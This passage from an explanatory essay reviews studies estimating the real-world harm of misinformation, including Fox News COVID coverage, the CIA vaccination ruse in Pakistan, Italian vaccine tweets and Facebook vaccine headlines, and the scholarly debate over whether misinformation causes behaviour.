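The size of these effects is still very uncertain. The standard error on the 26% implies a range of roughly 10% to 42%, and the direct comparison for the same day gives only 4%. Bursztyn and colleagues regard the direct comparison as a plausible lower bound. They suggest that errors in the audience data make it too small, and that the instrument shifts viewing most in counties with older residents, where the virus was deadlier. If the second explanation is right, the 26% describes those counties better than the country as a whole.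 The percentages are also approximate, because many counties had no cases or deaths yet and the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms. When they left each county out until its first case, the effects became smaller, and the effect on cases was no longer significant.

The timing is better evidence that the programmes had some effect. Independent readers rated how seriously each episode portrayed the threat, and the hosts' ratings differed most in mid-February. The gap in viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths later still. If the counties with more Hannity viewers had simply been less healthy or more careless, the difference would not have risen and fallen on this schedule.

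Other researchers have studied Fox News as a whole, using its channel number on cable systems as the instrument, and their results on deaths differ. Bursztyn and colleagues report that Ananyev and co-authors found a statistically significant effect of Fox News viewing on death rates, while Ash and co-authors found a positive effect that was not significant. These studies compare more Fox News viewing with less, rather than one host with the other. Because the network broadcast both a host who raised the alarm and a host who dismissed it, the average effect could easily be near zero.

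### Opinion, silence and a two-sided comparison

Hannity said almost nothing about the virus for most of February, and afterwards he gave opinions about how serious it was and whose fault the panic was, so much of his coverage did not consist of false statements. The 2020 version of the paper defined misinformation as statements that later turned out to be false, without claiming that they were unreasonable at the time. In February 2020, even experts such as Anthony Fauci, who directed the US infectious disease institute, were suggesting that the virus would probably be contained.

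Viewers seem to use opinion programmes as a source of facts. In an experiment with about 1,050 regular viewers of Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC, Bursztyn and colleagues offered a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date. Before guessing, participants could watch one clip from either a news programme or an opinion programme. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers chose an opinion programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no significant difference. So a host's opinion about a virus may affect viewers much as a factual claim would, even if it contains nothing a fact-checker could correct.

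The estimate also compares Hannity with Carlson, and both were outliers on American television. Some of the 26% may therefore reflect deaths that Carlson's warnings prevented rather than deaths that Hannity's reassurance caused. If Carlson's programme saved lives, it did so by frightening people early. It was not reliably accurate either, and he later hosted a virologist who alleged that the Chinese Communist Party had created the virus as a weapon.

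### Pakistan after the CIA's vaccination ruse

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To obtain DNA from the children in the compound, it recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city. *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July 2011, two months after American forces had killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban, who had spread rumours about vaccines for years, then stepped up their campaign against vaccination. They accused health workers of spying and claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

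Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used *difference-in-differences* to estimate how the ruse's discovery affected vaccination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vaccination rises from 50% to 52% in districts with little sympathy for the Taliban and falls from 45% to 41% in districts with a lot. The method assumes that vaccination would have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district if the ruse had never come to light. Here it would have risen by 2 points in both, so the estimated effect is −6 percentage points rather than −4. Districts may differ in wealth, religion or access to clinics without biasing the estimate, as long as those differences are stable.

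Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann measured sympathy by the vote share of a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. They used survey records of 18,795 young children and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card. For polio, they compared children born after the revelation with children who were already more than three months old at the time, because most parents decide about the first dose in those first three months. For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio and by 5.4 for both measles and the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine.

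The working paper's abstract reports a fall of 12 to 20% per standard deviation of Islamist support, while the published version, *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022), reports 23 to 39%. The published figure is larger because it compares districts at the 90th percentile of support with districts at the 10th, which are nearly two standard deviations apart. The working paper reports both figures, so the effect did not double between versions. Both are also proportions of low starting rates. Only 28% of the children had a confirmed measles vaccination, so a fall of 5.4 percentage points is a fall of nearly 20%. The gap between high-support and low-support districts widened by about 10 or 11 percentage points. The two economists' summary for the Cato Institute gives a lower figure of 9 to 13% per standard deviation, so the exact size of the effect is less settled than the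 published range suggests.

These numbers don't measure the fall in vaccination across Pakistan as a whole, because the method subtracts any change common to all districts, including any effect the news had on parents everywhere.

The main assumption held up reasonably well, since vaccination rates in high- and low-support districts showed no sign of diverging among children born too early for the revelation to affect them. Vaccine supply doesn't explain the result, because the number of vaccination drives followed similar trends across districts, and the Taliban's attacks on health workers began only in July 2012, when the last children in the sample were being born. Parents in high-support districts also became less likely to consult a formal doctor about a sick child.

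These parents had heard the true story that a doctor had used a vaccination campaign for espionage, along with false rumours that the polio vaccine sterilised children. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue that the true story made the false ones more credible and that their estimates capture the combined effect. Two findings suggest that the false rumours mattered. The fall in polio vaccination was about 3 points larger for girls than for boys, and many of the sterilisation rumours were specifically about girls. The fall was also larger in districts where more people distrusted or avoided the mainstream media, which had reported the ruse but generally supported vaccination. However, the data on media attitudes come from a 2013 survey, after the events, so the ruse may itself have changed which media people trusted. Even if the rumours caused most of the fall, they might have had much less effect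 without a real scandal behind them. The rumours had circulated for years before 2011, and the study measures only what changed afterwards.

### Vaccine scepticism on Italian Twitter

Both of those episodes involved broadcasts, sermons or other older channels. In *Vax Populi*, Giaccherini, Kopinska and Rovigatti (2023) studied social media. They matched Italian tweets about vaccines from 2013 to 2018 with each municipality's vaccination and hospital records, and used a language-processing program to classify each tweet's stance. A rise of 10 percentage points in a municipality's anti-vaccine stance lowered coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine by 0.43 percentage points, from an average of 89.5%.

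People who doubt vaccines follow others who doubt them, so in such data, reading sceptical posts may be a result of scepticism. The researchers therefore use friends of friends as an instrument for exposure to sceptical posts. For example, a mother might follow a football reporter who never tweets about vaccines but who follows some accounts that oppose vaccination. She did not choose the reporter for his views on vaccines, so the opinions of the accounts he follows should be unrelated to her own initial views, but some of those opinions may still reach her. The method is weakened by the fact that people choose whom to follow for many reasons, including politics and class, which could link her to the accounts the reporter follows even if no tweet influenced her.

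The researchers found no significant effect on uptake of vaccines that false stories had not targeted, including the meningococcal and pneumococcal vaccines. Before 2017 the state recommended these vaccines but did not require them, as with the measles vaccine. A general distrust of medicine would presumably have lowered uptake of all of them, so the comparison offers some reassurance that such distrust does not explain the measles result.

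The estimate for hospital admissions is harder to accept. The same 10-point rise in anti-vaccine stance led to 2.1 more admissions for vaccine-preventable disease per 100,000 residents, from an average of 22. Italy had roughly 800 births a year per 100,000 residents at the time, so a 0.43-point fall in coverage leaves only three or four more of those children unvaccinated. Two more admissions is a lot for so few children, even with contagion, unless the scepticism had lasted for years and unvaccinated children had accumulated.

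The treatment again includes more than false statements. A tweet that opposes compulsory vaccination on grounds of personal freedom can count as anti-vaccine without making any factual claim. False claims that vaccines cause autism were circulating, and a court in Rimini had endorsed the link in 2012, but the study estimates the effect of anti-vaccine stance in general and doesn't isolate the effect of those claims.

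### Repeated messages from trusted sources

In all three cases people encountered the message many times, unlike participants in experiments with a single headline. Hannity's regular viewers saw him most evenings. Many also had little to compare him with, since 73% of the Fox viewers surveyed watched no other cable news network even once a week. In Pakistan, Taliban leaders spread their claims through Friday prayers, sympathetic newspapers and illegal radio programmes. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann describe one father, Hamid Aziz, who refused polio drops for his sons after the village cleric announced over a loudspeaker that the vaccine was bad for children. One of the boys was later paralysed by polio.

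People in a village who hear the same announcement can also act on it together. A parent with no opinion about the vaccine may refuse it because the neighbours have refused it, or because accepting it would look like siding against the cleric. The district-level estimate includes such parents, although they never acquired a false belief, and it may also include people who heard the rumour second-hand. The natural experiments are therefore better evidence about the total effect of a campaign than about the effect of one message, for which they are poor evidence. Nobody counted how many false claims each viewer or parent heard, so we can't soundly divide the 26% or the 5.8 points by the number of exposures to estimate the effect of a single statement, let alone of one private answer from a chatbot.

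Some effects also faded. Vaccination rates partly recovered among Pakistani children born after mid-2012, possibly because health workers had begun to enlist religious leaders and carry religious rulings in favour of vaccines. If so, the harm from a persistent campaign depends partly on how soon others counter it and how much authority they have.

### Harm passed on through contagion

A viewer who ignores a virus can infect people who have never watched the programme. Bursztyn and colleagues used an epidemic model to check whether a small audience could plausibly have caused so many extra deaths. In the model, a one-standard-deviation difference in viewing changes the habits of only about 1% of people. To reproduce the estimated effect on deaths, these people have to transmit the virus at a rate up to 27% higher than other people's, which raises the county's average rate by at most about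 2%.

Small differences like this compound. If each infected person infects 2% more people, the tenth round of infections is about 22% larger (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). In the model, about 95% of the additional deaths occur among people whose viewing did not change. The researchers urge caution about this figure, since the model ignores travel between counties and many of its inputs are uncertain. They also fitted the model to their own estimates, so it shows that those estimates are possible but does not independently confirm them.

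The Pakistani and Italian studies also found harm from contagious disease. In Pakistan, each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district a year, nearly doubling the average. Only about one infected child in 200 shows symptoms, so even a few cases point to widespread infection. According to another working paper version of *Vax Populi*, the additional hospital patients in Italy were people the vaccination programme did not target, such as newborns, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems.

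In the formula for expected harm, contagion belongs in the last factor, the average loss if someone acts on a false belief. For an infectious disease, that loss includes harm to everyone further down the chain of infection, which could be most of the total. The added harm depends on the stage of the epidemic, because an early infection leads to many more than one that occurs when most people are immune. A multiplier derived from COVID-19 would greatly overstate the harm when a patient takes two incompatible drugs, because the resulting illness doesn't spread to other people.

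## The Facebook vaccine study: persuasion multiplied by exposure

Experiments can measure how a message affects the people who read it, but not how it affects a whole country. The most complete attempt so far to extrapolate from experiments to a whole country is a May 2024 paper in *Science* by Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand. They estimated how much links on Facebook lowered Americans' intentions to get vaccinated against COVID-19 between January and March 2021, when the vaccines were first becoming available. A message changes behaviour on a large scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it, so the researchers measured persuasion and exposure separately and multiplied them.

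### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

The researchers first ran two randomised experiments with 18,725 Americans. In one, 8,603 people said how willing they were to be vaccinated before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average, according to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, a summary that quotes the paper at length. De Saint Laurent and colleagues found no effect of single headlines, but their sample was much smaller and could easily have missed an effect of this size. The other experiment used the same procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

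The researchers then examined what made a headline discouraging. Separate raters judged whether each headline was surprising, plausible, familiar or favourable to a political party, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only implied harm consistently predicted the effect on intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more than accurate ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for implied harm. There was also no significant difference between headlines from mainstream and disreputable outlets.

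This finding allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of headlines they had not tested. They collected 13,206 links about the vaccines that people had publicly shared more than 100 times. The experiments had used about 144 participants per headline, so testing every link this way would have required about 1.9 million people. Instead, the researchers predicted each link's effect from crowd ratings and language-processing software.

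Finally, they multiplied each predicted effect by the number of views, using data that Facebook had released to researchers. In outline, the calculation is:

> Fall in intentions per user = sum over all links of (predicted fall per view × views) ÷ number of users

The links had 2.7 billion views among about 233 million American users, or roughly 12 per user. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation accounted for 8.7 million views, or 0.3%. The most-viewed link, the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, alone had 54.9 million views, according to *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook*.

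### A weak message seen often

CIDRAP's *Study* reports that unflagged content casting doubt on the vaccines lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, 46 times the 0.05 points for flagged misinformation. The smaller figure can be checked roughly by hand, and the same arithmetic shows how the number of views can outweigh persuasiveness. In the table below, the effects per view in the second and third rows are invented, as is the third row's number of views.

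| Content | Fall in intentions per view | Views | Views per user | Fall per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged misinformation | 1.5 pp | 8.7 million | 0.04 | 0.06 pp |
| The *Tribune* headline, if a third as persuasive | 0.5 pp | 54.9 million | 0.24 | 0.12 pp |
| Other sceptical stories, if half as persuasive | 0.75 pp | 500 million | 2.1 | 1.6 pp |

If each view of the *Tribune* headline had lowered vaccination intentions by only 0.24 points, the headline would have done as much damage as all the flagged links together. The sceptical stories must have had a larger effect on average, at least half a point per view, because they lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user and CIDRAP puts their views in the hundreds of millions.

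Together, flagged and unflagged content lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points, equivalent to 5.4 million of the 233 million users. The researchers' rough figure of 3 million lost vaccinations implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations, about the same ratio as in Webb and Sheeran's meta-analysis. Allen calls the 3 million a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The result has been overstated elsewhere. Walsh, in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, quotes Allen as saying that people who saw the content were 2.3 points less likely to get vaccinated, but the figure is an average over all users and concerns intentions.

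### What the 46-fold difference compares

The comparison is between flagged and unflagged links, not exactly between false and true ones. Fact-checkers cannot check everything, and websites rated as having low credibility drew 5.1% of the views, 17 times the share of flagged misinformation. If everything on those sites were false and as discouraging as the debunked items in the experiment, which is surely an exaggeration, it would account for about 0.9 of the 2.3 points. About 1.4 points would still come from more reputable sites, so misleading coverage would still have done more harm than outright falsehood, but the factor of 46 would no longer hold.

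Flagged links were also rare partly because Facebook showed them to fewer people. The small effect of flagged misinformation is therefore an estimate of the harm that remained after moderation. Without moderation, the gap might have been much narrower.

### Assumptions and the direction of their errors

The experiments measured intentions to get vaccinated, and treating these as actual vaccinations would overstate the harm. The figure of 3 million allows for this gap between intentions and behaviour, but not for persuasion fading over time. Participants answered shortly after reading, whereas many Facebook users had to wait weeks before they were eligible for a vaccine and could have forgotten the headline by then. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a chatbot's arguments about immigration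 immediately and again five weeks later, when 57% of it remained. If the effect of vaccine headlines faded similarly, the estimate is too high.

Adding up the effects assumes that twenty views by one person do as much harm as one view by each of twenty people. This also makes the estimate too high if the twentieth alarming headline has less effect than the first. Van der Linden and colleagues note that repeating a claim increases belief most during the first few exposures. But participants had presumably seen plenty of vaccine news before the experiments, so the measured effect may be that of a late exposure. The calculation would then understate the effect of early exposures.

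The method also assumes that people pay as much attention to a headline in their feed as in a survey. Paid survey participants will probably read the headline, while Facebook users may scroll past it, so this assumption makes the estimate too high. Testing headlines without the articles was realistic, however, since Walsh reports that more than 90% of people read only the headlines when browsing social media. A friend's comment above the link could make a headline more persuasive than it was in the experiment.

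Removing a link might also have less effect than the calculation implies, because some users would have heard about the doctor's death on television anyway.

VaccineNation's summary describes the result as a lower bound because the data cover only links and leave out videos, photographs and text posts. But for the links it includes, the estimate is more likely too high than too low, since fading, diminishing effects and inattention all push it upwards.

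### Advertisements tested in the feed

Advertising experiments avoid the problem of artificial attention, because people see the messages while using Facebook as usual. *Digital public health interventions at scale* (Athey, Grabarz et al., 2023) pooled 819 randomised experiments with COVID-19 vaccination advertisements, which health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram between December 2020 and November 2021. In each experiment, the platform randomly chose which users would see the advertisement and later asked some people in both groups a question about vaccines. On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. The analysis covers nearly every such experiment on the two platforms, so publication bias is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers had ties to Meta, which owns both platforms, and one was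 an employee.

The advertisements had their largest effect, 1.23 points, on knowledge of where to get a vaccine. Their effect on willingness to get vaccinated, the outcome closest to the one Allen, Watts and Rand measured, was only 0.10 points, with an uncertainty range from about −0.7 to +0.9. The 0.10-point estimate is one-fifteenth of the effect of a debunked item in their experiment. The platform did not survey users in the advertising group who had scrolled past the advertisement, so inattention is not the main explanation for the small effect. Alarming news may affect people more than a health agency's reassurance, especially if they recognise the reassurance as advertising. The top of the uncertainty range is also compatible with the half-point or more per view that the Facebook estimate requires. Even so, the advertising results are a reason to suspect that messages have less effect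 in a feed than in a survey.

Athey and colleagues also multiply persuasion by exposure. The advertisements reached 2.1 billion people, so an effect of 0.55 percentage points implies that they changed about 11.6 million people's answers. To convert answers into vaccinations, the researchers compared 2,710 American counties and found that each additional favourable answer was associated with about 0.6 more vaccinations. Applied to the 5.4 million lost intentions on Facebook, this ratio gives 3.2 million lost vaccinations, close to the published figure. But counties with more favourable answers may also have older residents or more clinics, so the ratio doesn't show what happens when an advertisement changes someone's answer. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this.

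Trials that measured behaviour have had mixed results. UNICEF posts promoting vaccination did not change coverage in Ukraine, India or Pakistan, according to *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage*, though by early 2022 most people who were easy to persuade had probably been vaccinated. In the United States, doctors and nurses recorded short videos asking people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* reports a randomised trial that compared counties where most areas received the videos with counties where few did. In phone location data, the distance people travelled before the holidays fell by about 1 percentage point more in the heavily targeted counties, but the share of people who left home on the holiday did not change. Messages in a feed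 can therefore affect behaviour, but the effects are so small that detecting them took a trial that reached millions of people.

### A cross-check from Twitter

In *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) used retweets to measure how much anti-vaccine content reached each American county, then fitted an epidemic model to the counties' vaccinations and infections. Without showing headlines to anyone, they estimated that the tweets led to about 750,000 vaccine refusals between February and August 2021, with a range of 572,000 to 926,000.

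This is a quarter of the Facebook figure, which is plausible for a smaller platform, but it is weak confirmation. The range covers uncertainty within the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. The model adjusts for how hesitant each county was at the start, but a local politician who turned against the vaccines that spring could have increased both the tweets and the refusals.

Bollenbacher and colleagues also estimate the harm from the refusals, which Allen, Watts and Rand did not. They calculate that vaccinating the 750,000 people would have prevented about 29,000 infections and 430 deaths among them by August, or one death for about every 1,700 refusals. At that rate, 3 million missed vaccinations would mean roughly 1,700 deaths in the same period. Both totals leave out people whom the unvaccinated infected and everyone who died later.

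### What a chatbot version would need

Chen and colleagues applied the two steps to chatbots that try to persuade voters. In experiments with 10,417 people, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos, but the researchers concluded that they were not yet a substantial threat to democracy because campaigns have difficulty getting voters to talk to chatbots. That obstacle disappears when people ask a chatbot for information on their own initiative, as they often do. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages from users to chatbots and found that users were seeking information or an explanation in 64.7% of them.

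Usage logs of this kind could supply the exposure half of the calculation, but they would need more detail. On Facebook, 54.9 million people saw the same headline, so one test could apply to all of them. Chatbots word their answers differently each time, and most answers reach only one person. Researchers would have to group conversations by type of question, such as whether two medicines are safe together, and count how many people ask each type. They would then check a sample of the answers to see how many are false.

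Estimating persuasion would require experiments on the answers themselves. Researchers could recruit people who have the question, randomly assign them to read a true answer, a false answer or whatever they would otherwise have consulted, and measure what they then believe and intend to do. The Facebook results suggest that raters should also judge what each answer implies about the reader's decision, since the degree to which a headline implied that the vaccine was harmful predicted its effect better than whether it was false. Allen and Rand's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, in Scientific American, suggests identifying misleading content by testing its effect on relevant beliefs. Such a test could also catch chatbot answers that are accurate but leave the reader with a wrong impression.

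Chatbot developers hold most of the logs this would require. Facebook could release view counts without revealing what any one person had read, but a conversation about someone's medicines is much harder to make anonymous. Developers might therefore have to group and count the conversations in-house and publish only the totals for each type of question.

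## The case against large misinformation effects, and the replies

Duncan Watts co-wrote both the Facebook vaccine study, published in May 2024, and an article in *Nature* the following month arguing that public debate overstates the harm of false content online. The study attributed 46 times as much damage to unflagged stories as to flagged misinformation, so a reader can accept it and still think that outright fake news does little damage. Another commentary in *Nature* that year called online misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think, as Scientific American reported. The dispute is partly about what counts as misinformation and partly about what causes people to act.

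### Low and concentrated exposure

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan, Watts and colleagues object to large numbers quoted without a total for comparison. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, but they made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000.

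People also consume this material unevenly, which averages don't show. Between 2016 and 2019, less than 1% of Americans accounted for 85% of the consumption of vaccine-sceptical content. Many heavy consumers seek it out. Only 0.4% of YouTube's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and when the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall, because users moved to similar sites.

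Concentration of exposure among a few readers does not by itself reduce the total harm. If every view did the same damage, 100 views would do as much harm to one reader as to 100 readers. The total is smaller if the heavy readers were already convinced, and larger if repeated exposure pushes a few of them into violence or into refusing treatment. Budak and colleagues place the greatest risk among heavy consumers and want platforms held accountable for it. They also expect more false content in countries outside the US and Western Europe, where there is little research and platforms moderate less. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent combating false or misleading content went to content outside the US.

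The critics' reply overlaps with this. Tay and colleagues point out that a hesitant person who searches for information about vaccines will find more misinformation than someone who comes across it by accident, so misinformation can do harm even if overall consumption is low. Sander van der Linden, the Cambridge psychologist who led the American Psychological Association's consensus statement, argued in a podcast debate with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier that a campaign aimed at a susceptible minority could decide a close election (Borel and Rothschild 2024, *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?*). Berger (2024), another critic, objects that the *Nature* article refutes only "three very specific claims": that average exposure is high, that algorithms are mainly responsible for it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. Misinformation could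 still seriously harm some people even if all three are false.

### What counts as misinformation

Estimates of exposure vary widely with what researchers count and what they divide it by. The first four rows below come from Budak and colleagues, and the last is a rough figure van der Linden gave in the debate.

| What was counted | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news websites | Americans' whole media diet, including television | 0.1% |
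| Untrustworthy websites | Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany, 2017–2021 | 0.1–4.4% |
| 490 untrustworthy websites | Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election | 5.9% |
| Untrustworthy sources | Political links seen on Twitter during the 2016 campaign | 6.7% |
| Misleading health information | What people see in their feeds | perhaps 20–30% |

The highest figure is 300 times the lowest, but the rows do not contradict each other. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) use this point to answer the low-exposure argument in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, where they call the prevalence of misinformation "nonnegligible" under reasonably inclusive definitions. Most of the low figures come from labelling whole websites, which misses misleading headlines in ordinary newspapers, such as the one on the *Chicago Tribune* story about the doctor. Tay and colleagues add that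 such figures also miss people who never saw the original falsehood but picked up the gist from friends or mainstream news. Labelling whole websites can also overstate exposure, because untrustworthy sites publish some true articles.

Van der Linden suspects that total exposure is higher than anyone has measured, partly because platforms withhold their data and would presumably publish it if it made them look good. But platforms have other reasons to withhold data, including privacy and cost, so their doing so is weak evidence of higher exposure.

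Sceptics object that a wide definition of misinformation includes too much. According to PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research*, some of them question whether politically biased information that is not false belongs in the category, even if it does harm. An estimate of harm can use either a wide or a narrow definition, as long as it uses the same one for exposure and persuasion. Multiplying the 20–30% exposure figure for misleading content by the effect of debunked conspiracy stories would combine the larger exposure figure with an effect measured on different content.

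### Weak evidence about behaviour

Adams et al. reviewed 149 articles on the causes and effects of misinformation. Of the studies they cite on behaviour, only one, which timed people tapping keys, showed a causal link. They distinguish two ways a falsehood might lead to harm, by creating a new belief or by strengthening an existing one until the person acts on it. Both assume that beliefs reliably drive behaviour. Yet health communicators widely accept that accurate information alone seldom changes what people do, so Adams et al. ask why false information should be enough.

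Some skeptics of large misinformation effects describe the evidence that would persuade them. For example, researchers could test whether people who see climate misinformation on social media eat more meat in a canteen over the next few days. Such experiments are rare, and the few that exist, such as a taste test of supposedly contaminated food, have mostly found no effect.

Osman (2023), who co-wrote the review, adds a historical argument in *Misinformation*, a popular summary of it. In 1858 *The New York Times* declared that the telegraph had caused "vast injury" to the public mind through the newspapers, a fear that now looks like a moral panic. But one mistaken alarm about an old technology is weak evidence about the size of misinformation's effect today.

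The best answer to the missing evidence comes from studies other than experiments on individual readers. The studies of Fox News, Pakistan and Italian Twitter all linked messages to illness or vaccination, though none isolated false statements. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues cites two more studies. Carrieri and co-authors found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine reduced childhood immunisation in Italy. Wilson and Wiysonge studied 166 countries from 2000 to 2018 and found that each additional point on a five-point scale of foreign disinformation was associated with a year-on-year drop of 2 percentage points in average vaccination coverage. The second result is weaker because countries that attract foreign disinformation may also have conflicts or failing clinics that reduce vaccination.

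Misinformation can also cause harm without changing private behaviour. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which conspiracy theories about climate change undermined support for climate policy. A government that loses that support may drop the policy.

The consensus statement nonetheless supports the sceptics on effect size. It describes the effects of misinformation as typically very large on beliefs, modest on attitudes and small on intentions. Some evidence does connect misinformation to behaviour, but it is thin, and most of it concerns vaccination and COVID-19.

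### Contributing causes

Adams et al. write that fears about misinformation would be justified if it were the "sole contributor" to these harms, rather than one of several factors. But few causes are the sole contributor to anything. In an example from Tay and colleagues, a struck match and oxygen both cause a fire, but the match is the better explanation, partly because oxygen is almost always present, unlike struck matches. Whoever struck the match should also have expected oxygen in the room, and courts consider this when they determine damages. Likewise, someone who spreads a false story about a vaccine can expect some of the audience to distrust health authorities already. That distrust helps explain why they believed the story, but the person who spread it still contributed to the result.

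The comparison can also favour the sceptics. If false stories about vaccines reach everyone and deep distrust is rare, distrust better explains who refuses vaccination. Tay and colleagues allow for this, saying that the better explanation depends on how common each factor is and how likely it is to be sufficient.

Both sides can be right about the same vaccine refusals. Suppose 200 parents distrust the health service. Without a rumour about a vaccine, 10 of them would refuse it, and after hearing the rumour, 50 refuse. If they had trusted the service, only 4 would have refused despite the rumour. Removing the rumour would therefore have prevented 40 of the 50 refusals, and removing the distrust would have prevented 46. One researcher can truthfully attribute 80% of the refusals to the rumour while another attributes 92% to distrust, because most of the refusals required both causes.

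An estimate of the rumour's harm needs the 40. Whether a government should work on the rumour or the distrust is a separate question, which depends on what each would cost to change. Mercier's case is largely about such priorities. He would not make work against misinformation a top priority, though he does not call it useless.

Tay and colleagues also argue that if misinformation were merely a symptom, removing all of it would change nothing, which they consider clearly implausible. They are right that this is implausible, but Mercier makes a weaker claim. He grants that misinformation can "play a role at the margin", which leaves open how large that role is.

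### Falsehoods as justifications

Mercier thinks the desire to act often comes before the misinformation that seems to cause it. Someone who wants to attack a neighbour, reject an election result or avoid a vaccine looks for a reason, and some outlet supplies one because there is an audience for it. Without that outlet, the person would find another reason or invent one. In the debate with van der Linden, he points out that every society with vaccines has had people who refused them. He says injecting a healthy baby with something derived from a disease is so counterintuitive that most parents' agreement is what needs explaining. He adds that advertising, political campaigns and religious proselytising all have very small effects, and that many people ignore even hurricane warnings.

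If he is right, people can sincerely cite a falsehood as the reason for something they would have done anyway. A mother who says she refused a vaccine because it causes autism may really believe the claim, but if she would have refused regardless, the falsehood caused none of the harm. Researchers cannot tell her apart from a mother whom the claim persuaded by using interviews and case histories.

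Van der Linden replies by asking where the earlier attitude came from. He says nobody wakes up with the idea that Jews control the media, so past propaganda may have produced the disposition that makes people receptive to new propaganda. Tay and colleagues accept that stereotypes and superstitions can arise spontaneously, but doubt that this can explain beliefs that go well beyond people's own experience. They argue the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism would probably not have spread without prominent media coverage of fraudulent research.

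That research, published by Andrew Wakefield in 1998, produced the sharpest factual disagreement in the debate. Mercier said that vaccine refusals rose slightly while doctors took the paper seriously and the media ignored it, and that vaccination did not fall when heavy coverage came later. Van der Linden said that there had been a massive drop. Borel and Rothschild found that vaccination did fall in the UK after the paper, and that Mercier was relying on a study of the US. Even the US example weakens Mercier's argument if doctors became reluctant because of the paper, as that study speculates, because a false claim would then have affected children's vaccination through doctors they trusted.

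The natural experiments in Pakistan and Italy also suggest that the content of false claims affected behaviour. In Pakistan, vaccination fell most among girls, whom the false stories had targeted, and in Italy it fell most for the vaccines named in the stories there. Parents who only wanted an excuse to avoid vaccination would have had little reason to follow the details of a rumour.

The justification argument is more convincing for the attack on the US Capitol, because many of the rioters had strong loyalties before they heard that the election was stolen. But one of the podcast's hosts suggests that a shared falsehood may still have brought together angry people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

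### Generative AI and the demand for falsehoods

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier extended the argument to generative AI in 2023. If demand limits how much misinformation people consume, software that makes falsehoods easier to produce will mostly add material that nobody reads. People looking for claims that an election was rigged could already find more than they had time to read. The closure of Parler also supports this view, since removing one supplier barely reduced consumption.

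One reply is that demand for misinformation is not fixed. Tay and colleagues describe a cycle in which distrust makes people more susceptible to misinformation, which then deepens their distrust. They also warn that vulnerable people may receive messages tailored to their weaknesses without seeking them out. The Fox News study, which relied on televisions that happened to be on, suggests that messages can affect people who did not look for them.

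Ecker, Spearing and colleagues argue in *Misinformation as strategy* (2026) that misinformation can serve to erode shared standards of truth and leave people uncertain and distrustful, as well as to persuade them. A flood of contradictory falsehoods could do this even if nobody believed any of them. Spotting a falsehood does not always prevent the damage either. In an example from Tay and colleagues, a Republican who recognizes that a Democrat's claim is false may think less of Democrats.

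Loss of trust is difficult to measure as a harm of misinformation, and public alarm may contribute to it. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, far above any figure in the table. Budak and colleagues accept that the mere presence of misinformation could lower trust, especially when people exaggerate how much of it there is. A decline in trust therefore doesn't measure the effect of the falsehoods alone.

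The demand argument is about people who want to believe the falsehood. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together usually wants the truth, so the argument may not apply to answers a chatbot gives in private.

### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

The two sides recently answered each other in the journal *American Psychologist*. Ecker and colleagues, in an article published online in December 2024, argued that misinformation affects important beliefs and behaviours. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that misinformation should not be ignored and that it shapes the specific form false beliefs take, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism. But they deny that this shows misinformation causes the behaviour, such as refusing a vaccine. In their view, polarisation and mistrust explain both why people accept the falsehood and why they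 act as they do.

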